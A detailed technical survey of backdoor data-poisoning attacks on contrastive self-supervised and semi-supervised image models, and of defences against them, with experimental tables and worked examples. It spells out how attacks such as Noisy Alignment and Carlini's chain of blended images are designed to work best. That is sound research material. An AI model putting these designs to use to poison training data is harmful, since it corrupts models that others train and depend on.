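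CTRL's success depends on which alterations the defender uses. Li and colleagues tested it without blurring, which is part of standard SimCLR. When *Noisy Alignment* repeated the attack on CIFAR-10, the success rate was between 11.2% and 22.0% with blurring and between 40.1% and 81.1% without it. On ImageNet-100 with blurring, the rate never exceeded 4.7%. An attacker could probably raise these rates somewhat by using lower-frequency waves, which blurring affects less, but Li and colleagues note that these are easier to see.

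### Two pictures in one image

Noisy Alignment exploits random cropping. Each poisoned image places a clean picture from the target class beside a picture of something else with the trigger in its centre. Contrastive learning relies on two random crops of an image showing much the same thing. If the target class is cats, one crop of a poisoned image may contain only a cat and the other only a truck with the trigger, but the loss still pulls their features together.

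The attacker can arrange the pictures to make such pairs as common as possible. For example, each picture might be 100 pixels wide and high, the trigger 20, and the defender's crops 60. If the pictures touch side by side, a crop's left edge can fall anywhere in a range of 140 pixels. The crop lies within the cat picture for 40 of those pixels, and within the truck picture, with the whole trigger visible, for another 40. The chance that one crop shows the cat and the other shows the stamped truck is therefore 2 × (40/140)², or about 16%. A 40-pixel gap between the pictures would reduce it to about 10%. The paper proves that the best layout has no gap and no border, with the trigger in the centre of its picture.

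The attack by Saha and colleagues nearly failed when only one copy contained the trigger, but both copies in that test still showed the same Rottweiler, so the network could match them by the dog without using the trigger. The two crops in a Noisy Alignment pair, by contrast, have no object in common, so the network can match them only by associating the trigger, or something else in the stamped picture, with the target class. Because the attacker uses many different stamped pictures, the trigger is the only reliable sign of that class.

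A second effect strengthens the attack. Let $u$ be the direction of the target class's features, with length 1, and split the features of a stamped image into a part of length $a$ along $u$ and a remainder $v_\perp$ at right angles to it. The cosine similarity with the target class is

$$\frac{a}{\sqrt{a^2+\lVert v_\perp\rVert^2}}.$$

With $a = 0.6$ and a remainder of length 0.8, the similarity is 0.6. Shrinking the remainder to 0.2 with $a$ unchanged raises the similarity to 0.95. So training on the mismatched crops also teaches the network to suppress whatever else is in a stamped image, such as the truck. The older attacks stamp only target-class images, so they don't train the network to do this.

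The table compares attack success rates from the paper's own tests.

| Dataset and attack | MoCo v2 | BYOL | SimSiam | SimCLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-100, patch on target class | 50.9% | 70.2% | 51.2% | 33.9% |
| ImageNet-100, CTRL | 1.1% | 4.7% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| ImageNet-100, Noisy Alignment | 84.8% | 71.4% | 97.1% | 64.8% |
| CIFAR-10, patch on target class | 67.6% | 40.1% | 69.1% | 69.2% |
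| CIFAR-10, CTRL | 11.2% | 13.4% | 13.4% | 22.0% |
| CIFAR-10, Noisy Alignment | 75.9% | 72.6% | 79.9% | 85.6% |

On ImageNet-100, the attacker again poisoned about 650 images, or 0.5%. The paper gives the same rate for CIFAR-10, but the roughly 2,500 images poisoned there would be 5% of that training set. The attack also requires pictures of the target class. Every poisoned image is a composite of two unrelated scenes, which a person looking through the images could notice, but self-supervised training sets are often too large for anyone to check.

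Captions give the attacker an even more direct route. CLIP, a contrastive method for images and text, trains two networks to give matching features to an image and its caption. *Noisy Alignment* added the trigger to 250 images out of about 50,000 and gave them captions describing the target class, and the attack succeeded 100% of the time. The false caption acts as a false label, so this is closer to a dirty-label attack than to poisoning through images alone. The models were also weak. One trained from scratch classified only 16.2% of clean images correctly, although the attack on it succeeded 93.1% of the time.

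### Learning the trigger and the category together

Detectors built for supervised backdoors rely on the network learning the trigger separately from everything else. In *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks*, Li, Pang and colleagues (2023) tested whether networks trained without labels also learn it separately. They trained supervised and contrastive networks to similar clean accuracy on the same datasets, poisoned with the same kinds of trigger, and compared what the networks had learned.

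In the supervised networks, the loss on poisoned images dropped early and their features formed a separate cluster, both usual signs of a backdoor. In the contrastive networks, the loss fell at a similar pace on poisoned and clean images, and the features of poisoned images mixed with those of clean images from the target class. In one test with MoCo on CIFAR-100, about 31% of a clean target-class image's nearest neighbours were poisoned, and roughly the same share came from its own class.

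Li and colleagues attribute this to how each kind of training uses an image stamped with the trigger, such as a picture of a cat. A supervised network can ignore the cat in a stamped image, because the trigger alone predicts the label, and it learns about cats from the clean images. As they strengthened the trigger in supervised training, the features of stamped images kept less and less information about the original picture, but the attack still worked. A contrastive network has to represent both the trigger, which links the stamped images to one another, and the cat, which links them to other cat images. If the trigger dominates the features, the stamped images are no longer linked to the other cats. Under SimCLR, the attack succeeded 57.0% of the time with a 5-pixel patch but only 0.1% of the time with a 10-pixel patch.

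The two kinds of feature also develop together through the network's layers. Li and colleagues cut off a poisoned extractor at four successive depths and fitted a classifier to each version. Clean accuracy rose from 64.5% to 72.1%, 79.3% and 83.1%, while the attack success rate rose from 15.2% to 54.2%, 82.3% and 86.4%. They found no layer at which a defender could keep most of the accuracy and remove the backdoor.

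The table shows how much of the poison two older detectors found when the attacker used a frequency trigger at a 1% poisoning rate on CIFAR-10.

| Detector | Supervised network | Contrastive network |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-backdoor learning, isolating 1% of images | 92.8% | 2.4% |
| Anti-backdoor learning, isolating 5% of images | 99.4% | 39.6% |
| SCAn, wrongly flagging 0.5% of clean images | 63.0% | 28.0% |

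Anti-backdoor learning isolates the images with the lowest loss, so it fails when poisoned and clean losses fall together. Isolating 1% of the images found about 12 of the 500 poisoned ones, compared with 5 expected by chance. Li and colleagues call the method ineffective, but the loss still contained some information. Isolating 5% found eight times as many poisoned images as expected by chance. However, only about one in thirteen of those isolated images was poisoned, so unlearning them would mostly damage correct knowledge.

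Mixed features also weaken SCAn, but how much depends on the trigger. With a patch trigger and a 2% false-alarm rate, SCAn found 76.7% of the poison in the contrastive network and 85.5% in the supervised one, a much smaller gap. Activation clustering gave the poisoned class a lower suspicion score than some clean classes, even though Li and colleagues supplied the labels it needs.

They also examined DBD's filter, but not the full defence. They trained an extractor and a head on poisoned data and compared the head's confidence in poisoned and clean images of the target class. Confidence was similar for both groups and varied less for the poisoned images, so a threshold could not separate them. They concluded that DBD would probably fail, but they did not run its MixMatch stage or report a final attack success rate. *Noisy Alignment* did not include DBD among the defences it tested.

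Because the stamped images really are cats, MixMatch would probably give them pseudo-labels that match the removed labels, and no stamped image would have a conflicting label. Tuning the whole network does change the features, but in Li and colleagues' tests of CTRL, it only reduced the attack's success rate from 86.3% to 71.7%. The closest full test is by Chen, Wu and Wang, whose attacks included SIG and mostly or always succeeded against DBD. However, they used a 10% poisoning rate, far above the 0.5% or 1% typical of attacks on self-supervised learning.

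### Cleaning images that have no labels

The stamped images lie among the cats but even closer to one another. In a SimCLR extractor that Li and colleagues trained on poisoned CIFAR-10, the stamped images formed a far denser cluster than any of the ten clean classes. A defender could therefore find the densest clusters without labels, delete them, and train again. Li and colleagues found the clusters with DBSCAN, which groups points that have at least a minimum number of neighbours within a fixed distance.

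| Poisoning rate | Minimum neighbours | Poison removed | Clean images removed | Attack success rate after retraining | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30 | 96.6% | 10.2% | 13.3% | 80.1% |
| 1% | 100 | 80.1% | 0.4% | 43.8% | 81.8% |
| 5% | 30 | 98.8% | 9.8% | 19.9% | 77.8% |
| 5% | 100 | 97.8% | 0.4% | 59.8% | 78.1% |

A rate of 13.3% is close to chance. In the last row, the filter missed only about 55 of 2,500 poisoned images, yet the attack still worked more than half the time. The lower threshold avoids this but also deletes a tenth of the clean images, and a defender who doesn't know the trigger cannot tell which threshold is right. At the 1% poisoning rate, another clustering method, OPTICS, removed 99.6% of the poisoned images and no clean ones, but it took an hour and a half, compared with about ten seconds for DBSCAN.

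Li and colleagues also pruned the parts of the network that react most strongly to small changes in their input. They can calculate this sensitivity from the weights alone. After the weak filter in the second row, pruning cut the attack's success rate from 43.8% to 12.6% and left clean accuracy at 79.6%. But they chose how much to prune by watching where clean accuracy began to fall, which requires labelled images.

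The density test relies on stamped images resembling one another more than ordinary images of the same class do. A trigger that varied from image to image might weaken the test, and the test could wrongly flag groups of near-identical clean photographs.

PatchSearch, a defence from 2023, uses a four-step plan to look for the trigger itself. *Cluster Activation Masking* introduces PoisonCAM, which follows the same plan but changes how the defender finds suspicious regions.

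1. Train an extractor on the suspect images and group its features with k-means.
2. In each image examined, find the small window that does most to determine the image's cluster.
3. Paste that window onto a fixed set of other images and count how many change cluster. A trigger should move many of them, and an ordinary piece of background few.
4. Use the highest-scoring windows to train a classifier that recognises poisoned images, delete the images it flags, and train a new extractor on the rest.

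For the second step, PatchSearch uses Grad-CAM, which highlights the regions that most affect a network's output. PoisonCAM instead masks random windows of the image. A mask scores 1 if it moves the image to a different cluster. Otherwise, it scores between 0 and 1, depending on how far the masked image lies from the centre of its cluster. Each pixel then gets the average score of the masks that covered it, and the window with the highest total is the likely trigger. For example, if the masks over the trigger score 1 and 0.7, and those over the background score 0 and 0.1, the averages are 0.85 for the trigger and 0.05 for the background.

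On ImageNet-100 with Rottweilers as the target, 3 of the 100 highest-scoring windows found by PatchSearch contained the trigger, compared with 96 for PoisonCAM. About 5.4% of the images flagged by PatchSearch's classifier were poisoned, compared with 49.3% for PoisonCAM's. PatchSearch could still work by deleting many clean images along with the poisoned ones. Over ten target classes, PatchSearch reduced the average attack success rate from 38.8% to 4.8%, and PoisonCAM reduced it to 0.7%. With laptops as the target, the attack still succeeded 24.5% of the time against PatchSearch. Clean accuracy was 69.3% without a defence, 66.9% with PatchSearch and 69.7% with PoisonCAM.

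Neither method needs trusted images, but both assume the trigger is a patch small enough to fit in a window. CTRL's pattern covers the whole picture, so no small mask can hide it. PoisonCAM also assumes covering the trigger moves an image to a different cluster. In this attack the stamped images are Rottweilers, so the assumption holds only if k-means puts stamped and unstamped Rottweilers in different clusters. The density results make this plausible when there are enough clusters.

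Noisy Alignment uses a patch, but PatchSearch failed against it. With MoCo v2, PatchSearch deleted 38,710 images, about 30% of the training set, but found only 46.3% of the poisoned images, and the attack succeeded 61.0% of the time. With SimSiam, the attack succeeded 77.1% of the time. One possible reason is that half of each poisoned image is an intact picture from the target class, which may determine the image's cluster as much as the patch does.

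Other defences try to disable the trigger without finding it. Saha and colleagues trained a new extractor to imitate the poisoned one on clean, unlabelled images, so the new one was never trained on images containing the trigger. When they used a quarter as many clean images as the full dataset contained, the number of images with the trigger that were assigned to the target class fell from 1,683 to 38, and accuracy fell from 50.1% to 44.6%. When they used only 5%, 54 images with the trigger were assigned to the target class, and accuracy fell to 32.1%. The defender must have images known to be clean to use this method.

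A defender without trusted clean images can change how training alters the suspect images. Adding strong random noise to the training images cut the CTRL attack's success rate to 16% and lowered accuracy by 2.1 points, but with noise about two thirds as strong, the attack still mostly worked. Against Noisy Alignment, the defender can require each crop to cover at least 80% of the image, so that both crops of a poisoned image contain parts of the two pictures it combines. This lowered the attack's success rate from 82.3% to 0.5%. It also lowered clean accuracy from 66.1% to 42.9%, because contrastive learning gets much of its accuracy from matching small, different crops.

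## Repeated pseudo-labelling and the feedback of errors, 2021 to 2025

In DBD's final stage, the network assigns new labels to the suspect images while it trains. Self-training relies on this step alone. A teacher network labels the images, and a student network trains on the teacher's most confident labels. The student then becomes the teacher and labels all the images again. Each round can correct the previous round's mistakes or multiply them.

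### How one round affects the next

*Towards Understanding How Self-training Tolerates Data Backdoor Poisoning*, a 2023 workshop paper by Pal and colleagues, uses the following version.

1. Train a teacher on the labelled images in the ordinary way.
2. Let the teacher predict a class for every image and note its confidence.
3. For each class, select the images that the teacher assigned to it most confidently. With 50,000 images in ten classes, the quota is 1,500 per class in the first round, 3,000 in the second, 4,500 in the third, and everything in the fourth.
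4. Continue training the same network on the selected images, using only the pseudo-labels. The result is the next teacher.
5. After the fourth round, train a new network from random weights on the last set of pseudo-labels.

The teacher assigns new pseudo-labels in every round, so a wrong one can be corrected later. However, the student that learned from it becomes the next teacher and may repeat the mistake on other images.

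Suppose the training data contains 100 frog images stamped with the trigger. Without the trigger, the score for "frog" would exceed the score for "cat" by 1 for ten of them, by 2 for twenty, by 3 for thirty and by 4 for forty. The trigger adds the same pull toward "cat" to every stamped image. For simplicity, the student accepts any label given with at least 95% confidence, which requires a score difference of about 3 when there are two classes. The pull rises by 1 after a round in which the accepted stamped images are labelled "cat", and falls by 1 after a round in which they are labelled "frog".

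| Round | Pull, starting at 4 | Accepted as "cat" | Pull, starting at 1 | Accepted as "frog" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 10 | 1 | 40 |
| 2 | 5 | 30 | 0 | 70 |
| 3 | 6 | 60 | −1 | 90 |
| 4 | 7 | 100 | −2 | 100 |

With a starting pull of 4, only the ten least frog-like images pass in the first round. Training on them strengthens the pull enough to admit twenty more, and by the fourth round the network is learning from all 100 frogs to associate the trigger with "cat". With a starting pull of 1, training on the same images under the same rule removes the backdoor. At 2 or 3, the student accepts no stamped images, so nothing changes.

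Real training doesn't move in such regular steps, but the example suggests how a defender could reverse the growth. Altering the images to hide the trigger while the teacher assigns labels would lower the pull, perhaps from 4 to 1. Adding enough stamped images with other labels would also counteract the pull.

### A teacher that already has the backdoor

Pal and colleagues treated 10,000 CIFAR-10 images as labelled and the other 40,000 as unlabelled. They stamped a 5-by-5-pixel patch in the lower right corner of 1,000 labelled images and gave those images the target label. A teacher trained on the labelled set had a clean accuracy of 81.45% and an attack success rate of 100%. They then ran the loop with and without poison in the unlabelled images.

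| Images given pseudo-labels | Poison among the unlabelled images | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled only | None | 80.06% | 0.81% |
| Unlabelled only | 10% | 72.22% | 100% |
| Labelled and unlabelled | None | 81.25% | 99.98% |
| Labelled and unlabelled | 10% | 76.45% | 99.98% |

The 0.81% is probably due more to the clean images than to the repetition. The procedure ends by training a network from random weights, in this case on images that don't contain the trigger. As with the similar repair by Saha and colleagues, the defender needs images known to be clean.

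Putting the labelled set back added 1,000 stamped images, only 2% of the data, and the backdoor returned. The teacher had learned the trigger perfectly, so its pseudo-labels for those images presumably matched the attacker's labels.

The quotas may also explain the drop in accuracy to 72.22%. The 40,000 unlabelled images included 4,000 with the trigger, while the quota for the target class was 1,200, 2,400 and 3,600 in the first three rounds. If the teacher was most confident about the images with the trigger, they would have filled the quota in all three rounds and left no room for real members of the class.

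### Better labels for the stamped images

Pal and colleagues' first remedy is to alter images strongly before the teacher labels them. They tried about thirty alterations on stamped test images and found none that worked against every trigger. The one they chose crops half of the image, enlarges it and turns it upside down. It greatly reduced the attack success rate, but the teacher then classified only about 20% of clean images correctly, so they altered only the images from the labelled set and let the teacher label the rest unaltered.

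Each of the last three columns in the table gives clean accuracy, then attack success rate. For the clean-label attack, the amount of poison is given as a share of the target class. The last three rows use all of CIFAR-10 as the labelled set and add 500,000 unlabelled photographs from another collection.

| Attack | Poison among the unlabelled images | First teacher | Loop without alteration | Loop with alteration |
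|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey patch | 10% | 81.65%, 100% | 75.32%, 100% | 70.45%, 75.02% |
| Colour patch | 10% | 81.45%, 100% | 76.45%, 99.98% | 70.42%, 50.90% |
| Grey patch | 1% | 81.65%, 100% | 80.85%, 100% | 73.37%, 2.40% |
| Colour patch | 1% | 81.45%, 100% | 80.48%, 100% | 71.49%, 4.98% |
| Clean-label | 25% | 82.45%, 99.63% | 81.40%, 98.57% | 73.39%, 44.90% |
| Grey patch, 500,000 extra | 1% | 94.32%, 100% | 89.09%, 99.98% | 84.81%, 14.41% |
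| Colour patch, 500,000 extra | 1% | 94.70%, 100% | 90.19%, 100% | 84.19%, 14.33% |
| Clean-label, 500,000 extra | 5% | 93.78%, 99.07% | 89.43%, 91.19% | 83.67%, 20.61% |

The remedy works well only when the unlabelled images contain little poison, and the reason may be the balance between two groups of stamped images. When 1% of the unlabelled images are poisoned, the teacher sees 400 stamped images unaltered and probably gives them the target label in the first round. It sees the 1,000 stamped images from the labelled set in altered form, and its labels for them should be spread over several classes. This larger group works against the backdoor. At 10%, there are 4,000 unaltered stamped images to the same 1,000 altered ones, and the attack still succeeds at least half the time. With the extra photographs, each group has about 5,000 images if the labelled set was again 10% poisoned, and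 the attack success rate is in between, at about 14%. That experiment used a different network, so the comparison is only suggestive.

The final networks are 8 to 11 points less accurate than the first teachers. The alteration accounts for 4 to 9 of those points, and the loop accounts for the rest. Pal and colleagues also chose the alteration by watching how it affected stamped images, which a defender who doesn't know the trigger cannot do. All the attacks used a small patch in the same corner, which a crop removes more easily than a pattern covering the whole image.

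The second remedy replaces the teacher in the first round. The defender trains SimCLR on all the images, groups the features of the labelled ones into ten clusters with k-means, and names each cluster after its most common label. Each image's first pseudo-label is the name of its nearest cluster. At a 10% poisoning rate, stamped frogs should be a small minority in a cluster of frogs, so the cluster's most common label is still "frog" and the stamped frogs receive it too. The loop then continues as before.

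Against the grey patch, this lowered the attack success rate from 100% to 0.92%. Clean accuracy fell from 81.65% to 71.95%, possibly because k-means does not guarantee one cluster per class, so two clusters can be assigned to the same class while another class gets none. The strong alteration cannot explain the drop, because this version doesn't use it when assigning labels. Pal and colleagues tested only this one attack and describe the result as preliminary.

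### A chain of unlabelled images

Semi-supervised learning normally starts from a small labelled set that somebody has checked. An attacker who controls only the unlabelled images can still cause the network to generate false pseudo-labels, which are then used in training.

Carlini (2021), in *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning*, demonstrated this with an attack on single test images. It isn't a backdoor, since there is no trigger, but it exploits the same feedback. To have a particular photograph $x^*$ of a frog classified as a cat, the attacker takes a labelled cat image $x'$ and adds blends of the two to the unlabelled data:

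$$x_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\,x'+\alpha\,x^*.$$

The blends run from the cat at $\alpha = 0$ to the frog at $\alpha = 1$. The network learns the labelled cat first and assigns the same label to the nearest blend. Once it is confident in that label, it trains on the blend, which leads it to label the next one the same way. In one run, the network classified the cat correctly after ten epochs and labelled the frog as a cat at about epoch 80.

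Carlini's best rule for spacing the blends placed them with density $1.5-\alpha$, which puts about 17 of 50 blends in the quarter of the path nearest the cat and 8 in the quarter nearest the frog. When a rule left too few blends near the frog, the label often spread only to about $\alpha = 0.9$.

The attack succeeded in seven of eight attempts against FixMatch, which combines confident pseudo-labels with consistency training. These attempts used 40 labelled images from CIFAR-10, and blends made up 0.1% of the unlabelled data. Across the methods and datasets tested, the success rate was 67% at 0.1% poisoning and 91% at 0.5%. The attack rarely worked on four older methods with about 60% accuracy. When Carlini made the newer methods less accurate by shortening their training and using a smaller network, they also became less vulnerable, because a network that learns less from its own labels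 gives the attacker less to exploit.

Carlini also found a way to detect the chain. Let $\delta_k(u)$ be the change in the model's prediction for image $u$ between epoch $k$ and the next. In essence, the test computes

$$I(u,v)=\sum_k \lVert \delta_k(u)-\delta_{k+1}(v)\rVert^2,$$

which is small when the changes in $v$ repeat those in $u$ one epoch later. If confidence in "cat" rises by 0.1, 0.5 and 0.2 for one blend, and by the same amounts an epoch later for the next, the sum is zero. The defender averages the five smallest values for each image. In a typical run, clean images averaged about 0.02 and every poisoned one was below 0.0002. Deleting the low-scoring images and training again stopped the attack at twice the computing cost. An ordinary backdoor doesn't need a chain of blends, and Carlini did not test the method on one.

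### Backdoors planted through pseudo-labels

Shejwalkar, Lyu and Houmansadr (2022), in *The Perils of Learning From Unlabeled Data*, turned the idea into a backdoor attack. Their attacker adds a faint, repeating grid to images of the target class, such as cats, and puts them among the unlabelled data. The network recognises the cats, labels the images "cat" and then trains on them with that label. It can learn to associate the grid with the label because the grid is a simpler pattern than a cat. The grid covers the whole image so that strong augmentations don't remove it.

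One hundred such images, 0.2% of CIFAR-10, produced an attack success rate of 88.1% against FixMatch and 96.8% against MixMatch, the method DBD uses in its final stage. The given labels were clean in these tests. Clean accuracy did not fall, and under FixMatch it was 2.4 points higher than without the attack. Shejwalkar and colleagues tracked FixMatch through training and found that the stamped images moved to the target pseudo-label first, and the attack success rate rose later.

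The attacker therefore benefits when the network labels the stamped images correctly. When the network recognised the target class only 65% or 72% of the time, it gave fewer stamped images the intended label, and the attack was weaker. More poison did not always strengthen the attack. With 0.5% of the data poisoned, the network gave some stamped images other labels and no longer connected the grid with a single class.

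Four defences designed for other settings did little to help. The most successful, neural attention distillation, lowered the attack success rate against FixMatch on CIFAR-10 from 88.1% to 64.0% and reduced accuracy by about five points. With anti-backdoor learning, the attack success rate was 89.3%.

Connor and Emanuele (2022), in *Rethinking Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks in the Context of Semi-Supervised Learning*, looked more closely at the changes in pseudo-labels. They stamped 500 images of one CIFAR-10 class, 1% of the data, with a visible pattern in all four corners and trained FixMatch with 250 labelled images. Like Turner and colleagues, they first changed the pixels slightly to make the images harder to classify. The average attack success rate was 73.7% without these changes and 93.6% when each pixel could change by up to 8 of its 255 levels, but the attack failed when the limit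 was 32 levels.

At the moderate setting, the share of stamped images with the target pseudo-label first grew steadily. Then nearly all the remaining stamped images quickly switched to it, including some that the network had confidently assigned to another class. The attack success rate, low until then, rose abruptly and stayed high. This matches the left half of the frog example, but with a much sharper turning point.

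The failure at 32 levels resembles the right half. The pixel changes were so strong that the stamped images were confidently labelled as many different classes, and the trigger no longer predicted any one of them. When Connor and Emanuele replaced 25 of 500 moderately changed images with strongly changed ones, the attack became slightly more effective, probably because the strongly changed images were harder for the network to classify and it relied more on the trigger. Replacing 125 made the attack fail.

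Shejwalkar and colleagues found that their attack weakened at 0.5% poison, while Connor and Emanuele's worked at 1%, so the labels don't scatter at the same poisoning rate in every case. The rate must depend on the trigger and on how well the network recognises the images beneath it.

Connor and Emanuele suggest discarding images whose pseudo-labels change rapidly during training. They did not test this rule. Ordinary images that are hard to classify can also change label several times. In weaker attacks, many stamped images receive the target label early and keep it, so the rule would miss them.

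### Filter, obstruct and dilute

*Filter, Obstruct and Dilute* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) presents a defence against these attacks called Backdoor Invalidator, which can be added to FixMatch and similar methods. Its three steps are filtering, obstructing and diluting, in that order.

The defender first blurs every training image with a Gaussian filter, which averages neighbouring pixels. Blurring weakens fine repeating patterns such as the grid, but also removes some detail.

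In the second step, the network learns which classes an unlabelled image does not belong to. These are called complementary labels. If $g_j(x)$ is the predicted probability of class $j$, the image receives the label "not $j$" with probability

$$\big(1-g_j(x)\big)\,\sigma,$$

where $\sigma$ is the share of unlabelled images for which the network gives the same prediction after light and heavy alterations. Suppose $\sigma = 0.5$ and the predictions for a stamped cat are 0.7 for "cat", 0.2 for "frog" and 0.1 for "ship". The chance of "not cat" is 0.15, of "not frog" 0.40, and of "not ship" 0.45. Early in training $\sigma$ is small, so the network gives itself few labels while its predictions are still poor. Wang, Geng and colleagues argue that a trigger is easy to connect with one class but harder to connect with the exclusion of all the others.

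In the third step, later in training, the defender blends images and their labels, as in MixMatch. Each blend pairs a confidently labelled image from the unlabelled set with an image from the labelled set, and the labelled-set image always makes up at least half of the mixture. Over many blends, the trigger appears with every class. The defender also gradually reintroduces the usual FixMatch loss.

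The next table shows what each step contributed against the grid. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then attack success rate.

| Steps added to FixMatch | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2%, 93.8% | 71.1%, 91.8% |
| Blur | 92.6%, 8.9% | 59.4%, 11.2% |
| Complementary labels | 86.4%, 1.2% | 53.1%, 0.2% |
| Blending | 93.9%, 26.7% | 70.4%, 53.8% |
| Blur and complementary labels | 84.1%, 0.4% | 51.3%, 0.3% |
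| All three | 93.4%, 2.5% | 65.4%, 3.2% |

Complementary labels alone nearly stop the attack, so the defence doesn't depend entirely on the blur. They also lower accuracy by 8 points on CIFAR-10 and 18 on CIFAR-100, but blending recovers much of that. Averaged over several attacks, the full defence lowered the attack success rate from 84.7% to 1.8%. The paper claims no loss of accuracy on clean data, but accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 5.7 points lower than the grid's.

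Wang, Geng and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, complementary labels lead to the same best classifier as ordinary labels. The proof concerns general accuracy and does not model a trigger, so the evidence that the defence works against backdoors comes only from the experiments. The defence weakened in these experiments as the amount of poison increased. The attack success rate reached 7.6% when the attacker stamped the trigger on half of the target class in CIFAR-10, and 21.3% with the whole target class stamped in CIFAR-100.

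The defence assumes that somebody has inspected the labelled set and that its labels can be trusted. This set had 4,000 images in the main CIFAR-10 tests. Forty were enough to hold the attack's success rate to 3.2%, although the model's accuracy dropped to 78.1%. If the labelled images are poisoned too, the network learns false labels directly and the blending spreads them. Wang, Geng and colleagues tried adding older defences for that case, but these could not find the poison among so few labelled images.

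### When repetition helps

For repetition to weaken a backdoor, the trigger must not predict the target class among the images that the student accepts. If $\hat y$ is the pseudo-label and $t$ the target class,

$$\Pr[\hat y=t\mid\text{trigger}]$$

must not be much higher than the same probability for images without the trigger. In the worked case, a teacher that ignores the trigger labels the 2,500 stamped images as frogs, ships and so on. Almost none get the label "cat", compared with 10.5% of the other 47,500 images. Repetition then produces more and more stamped images with correct labels, and these counteract the backdoor.

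Whether this happens depends largely on the early rounds. With the same grey patch, the loop ended at 100% when a backdoored teacher wrote the first labels and at 0.92% when SimCLR clusters supplied them. Wang, Geng and colleagues similarly found that, of two networks trained on the same poisoned data, the one that started from weights learned on clean ImageNet images was much less vulnerable than the one that started from random weights, especially in the first 100,000 training steps. Those pretrained weights require trusted outside data, and the adaptive splitting of Gao and colleagues also needs a few verified examples.

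Clean-label poison violates this condition even when every pseudo-label is correct. If the attacker has stamped a trigger on 2,500 real cat images, an accurate teacher labels all of them "cat" but only about 5% of the other images, and further rounds of pseudo-labelling don't change these proportions.

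## Starting from a few verified examples, 2022 to 2026

Adaptive splitting (ASD), which Gao and colleagues presented in 2023, uses a few verified images to guide the early rounds of pseudo-labelling. The defender needs ten verified clean images per class, which on CIFAR-10 comes to 100 images, or 0.2% of the training set. ASD builds a clean pool around these images and trains the whole network with MixMatch from the start, so it has no separate self-supervised stage.

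### How the clean pool grows

Training on CIFAR-10 lasts 120 epochs, and the defender redraws both pools at every epoch. For the first 60 epochs, the clean pool contains the seeds and the images in each class with the lowest symmetric loss (the noise-tolerant loss that DBD also uses). The number of these added images grows by 10 per class every 5 epochs. All remaining images form the suspect pool, and training ignores their labels.

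In the worked case, the network starts from ten verified cat images, none of which has the square, so a frog stamped with the square and labelled "cat" should have a high loss. The defender can be very selective, because even at epoch 59 only 110 of the 7,500 images labelled "cat" are accepted in addition to the verified ten.

At epoch 60, the defender stops choosing examples class by class and selects the half of the whole training set with the lowest loss. From epoch 90, the defender still selects half of the training set but uses a different test.

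| Epochs | How images enter the clean pool | Size on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | Seeds only | 100 |
| 5–9 | Seeds, plus the 10 lowest-loss images per class | 200 |
| 30–34 | Seeds, plus the 60 lowest-loss images per class | 700 |
| 55–59 | Seeds, plus the 110 lowest-loss images per class | 1,200 |
| 60–89 | Lowest-loss half of the whole set | 25,000 |
| 90–119 | Half whose loss falls least in a trial epoch | 25,000 |

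The defence depends on using class quotas in the early epochs and dropping them at epoch 60. When Gao and colleagues removed the quotas from the early epochs, the small pool became unbalanced and accuracy collapsed. When they kept the quotas after epoch 60, the defence failed against BadNets at 20% poisoning, because the quota for the target class let in more poisoned images. Enlarging the pool faster in the early epochs raised accuracy sooner, but could let in so many poisoned images that the defence failed, especially under WaNet and the label-consistent attack.

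### The virtual model

The low-loss half of the data consists mostly of easy images. A clean frog in an unusual pose can have a high loss, and so can a stamped frog labelled "cat", so the loss alone does not separate them. ASD therefore tests how quickly the network can learn each label. The defender copies the network and trains the copy, called the virtual model, for one epoch on all the given labels, including the false ones. If $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $\theta'$ for the copy's, each training step and the resulting score are

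$$\theta' \leftarrow \theta'-\beta\,\nabla_{\theta'} L_{\text{CE}}(\theta'),\qquad r(x,y)=L_{\text{SCE}}(x,y;\theta)-L_{\text{SCE}}(x,y;\theta').$$

Here $L_{\text{CE}}$ is cross-entropy, $L_{\text{SCE}}$ is the symmetric loss, and the learning rate $\beta$ is 0.015. The score $r$ is the amount by which an image's loss has fallen. The defender puts the half of the training set with the smallest $r$ in the clean pool and discards the copy.

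The table applies the symmetric loss, with the same constants as before, to three invented images.

| Image | Probability of the given label, before and after | Loss, before and after | Fall $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy clean frog | 0.95, 0.97 | 0.47, 0.28 | 0.19 |
| Hard clean frog | 0.05, 0.10 | 9.05, 8.52 | 0.53 |
| Stamped frog labelled "cat" | 0.02, 0.95 | 9.42, 0.47 | 8.95 |

The copy learns the trigger within one epoch, as in anti-backdoor learning, and the stamped frog's loss drops almost to zero. The hard frog has no such shortcut, so it enters the clean pool with the easy one, although its loss had been almost as high as the stamped frog's. In tests without this final stage, accuracy reached only about 80%.

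The test works only if the network has not yet learned the trigger, so the virtual model cannot correct a failure in the earlier stages. A backdoored network would already give the stamped frog's label a probability near 0.95, so the image's loss could hardly fall and the image would enter the clean pool.

The settings for the trial epoch also matter. When the copy trained for several epochs instead of one, it learned the hard clean images too, and accuracy fell. Accuracy also fell when the learning rate was too low, probably because the copy learned even easy images slowly, so they filled the pool. Updating every layer at a 1% poisoning rate let in more poison. Gao and colleagues describe updating the last three layers with the Adam optimiser in their main text, but the final layer and half of the extractor with plain gradient descent in their appendix.

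### Results and retests

Gao and colleagues tested six attacks on each of four datasets. Each cell gives average clean accuracy, then average attack success rate.

| Dataset | No defence | ASD |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.2%, 99.4% | 93.3%, 1.1% |
| GTSRB | 97.4%, 99.9% | 97.0%, 0.1% |
| ImageNet subset | 80.0%, 90.1% | 82.7%, 0.3% |
| VGGFace2 subset | 91.4%, 99.3% | 91.4%, 0.5% |

No attack on CIFAR-10 succeeded more than 1.7% of the time against ASD. The average success rate against DBD was 17.0%, because DBD failed completely against the input-aware attack. ASD kept success rates below 4% when the poisoning rate for BadNets, the blended attack and WaNet varied between 1% and 20%. It reached 93.8% accuracy on unpoisoned CIFAR-10, and a run took 9,990 seconds, or under three hours.

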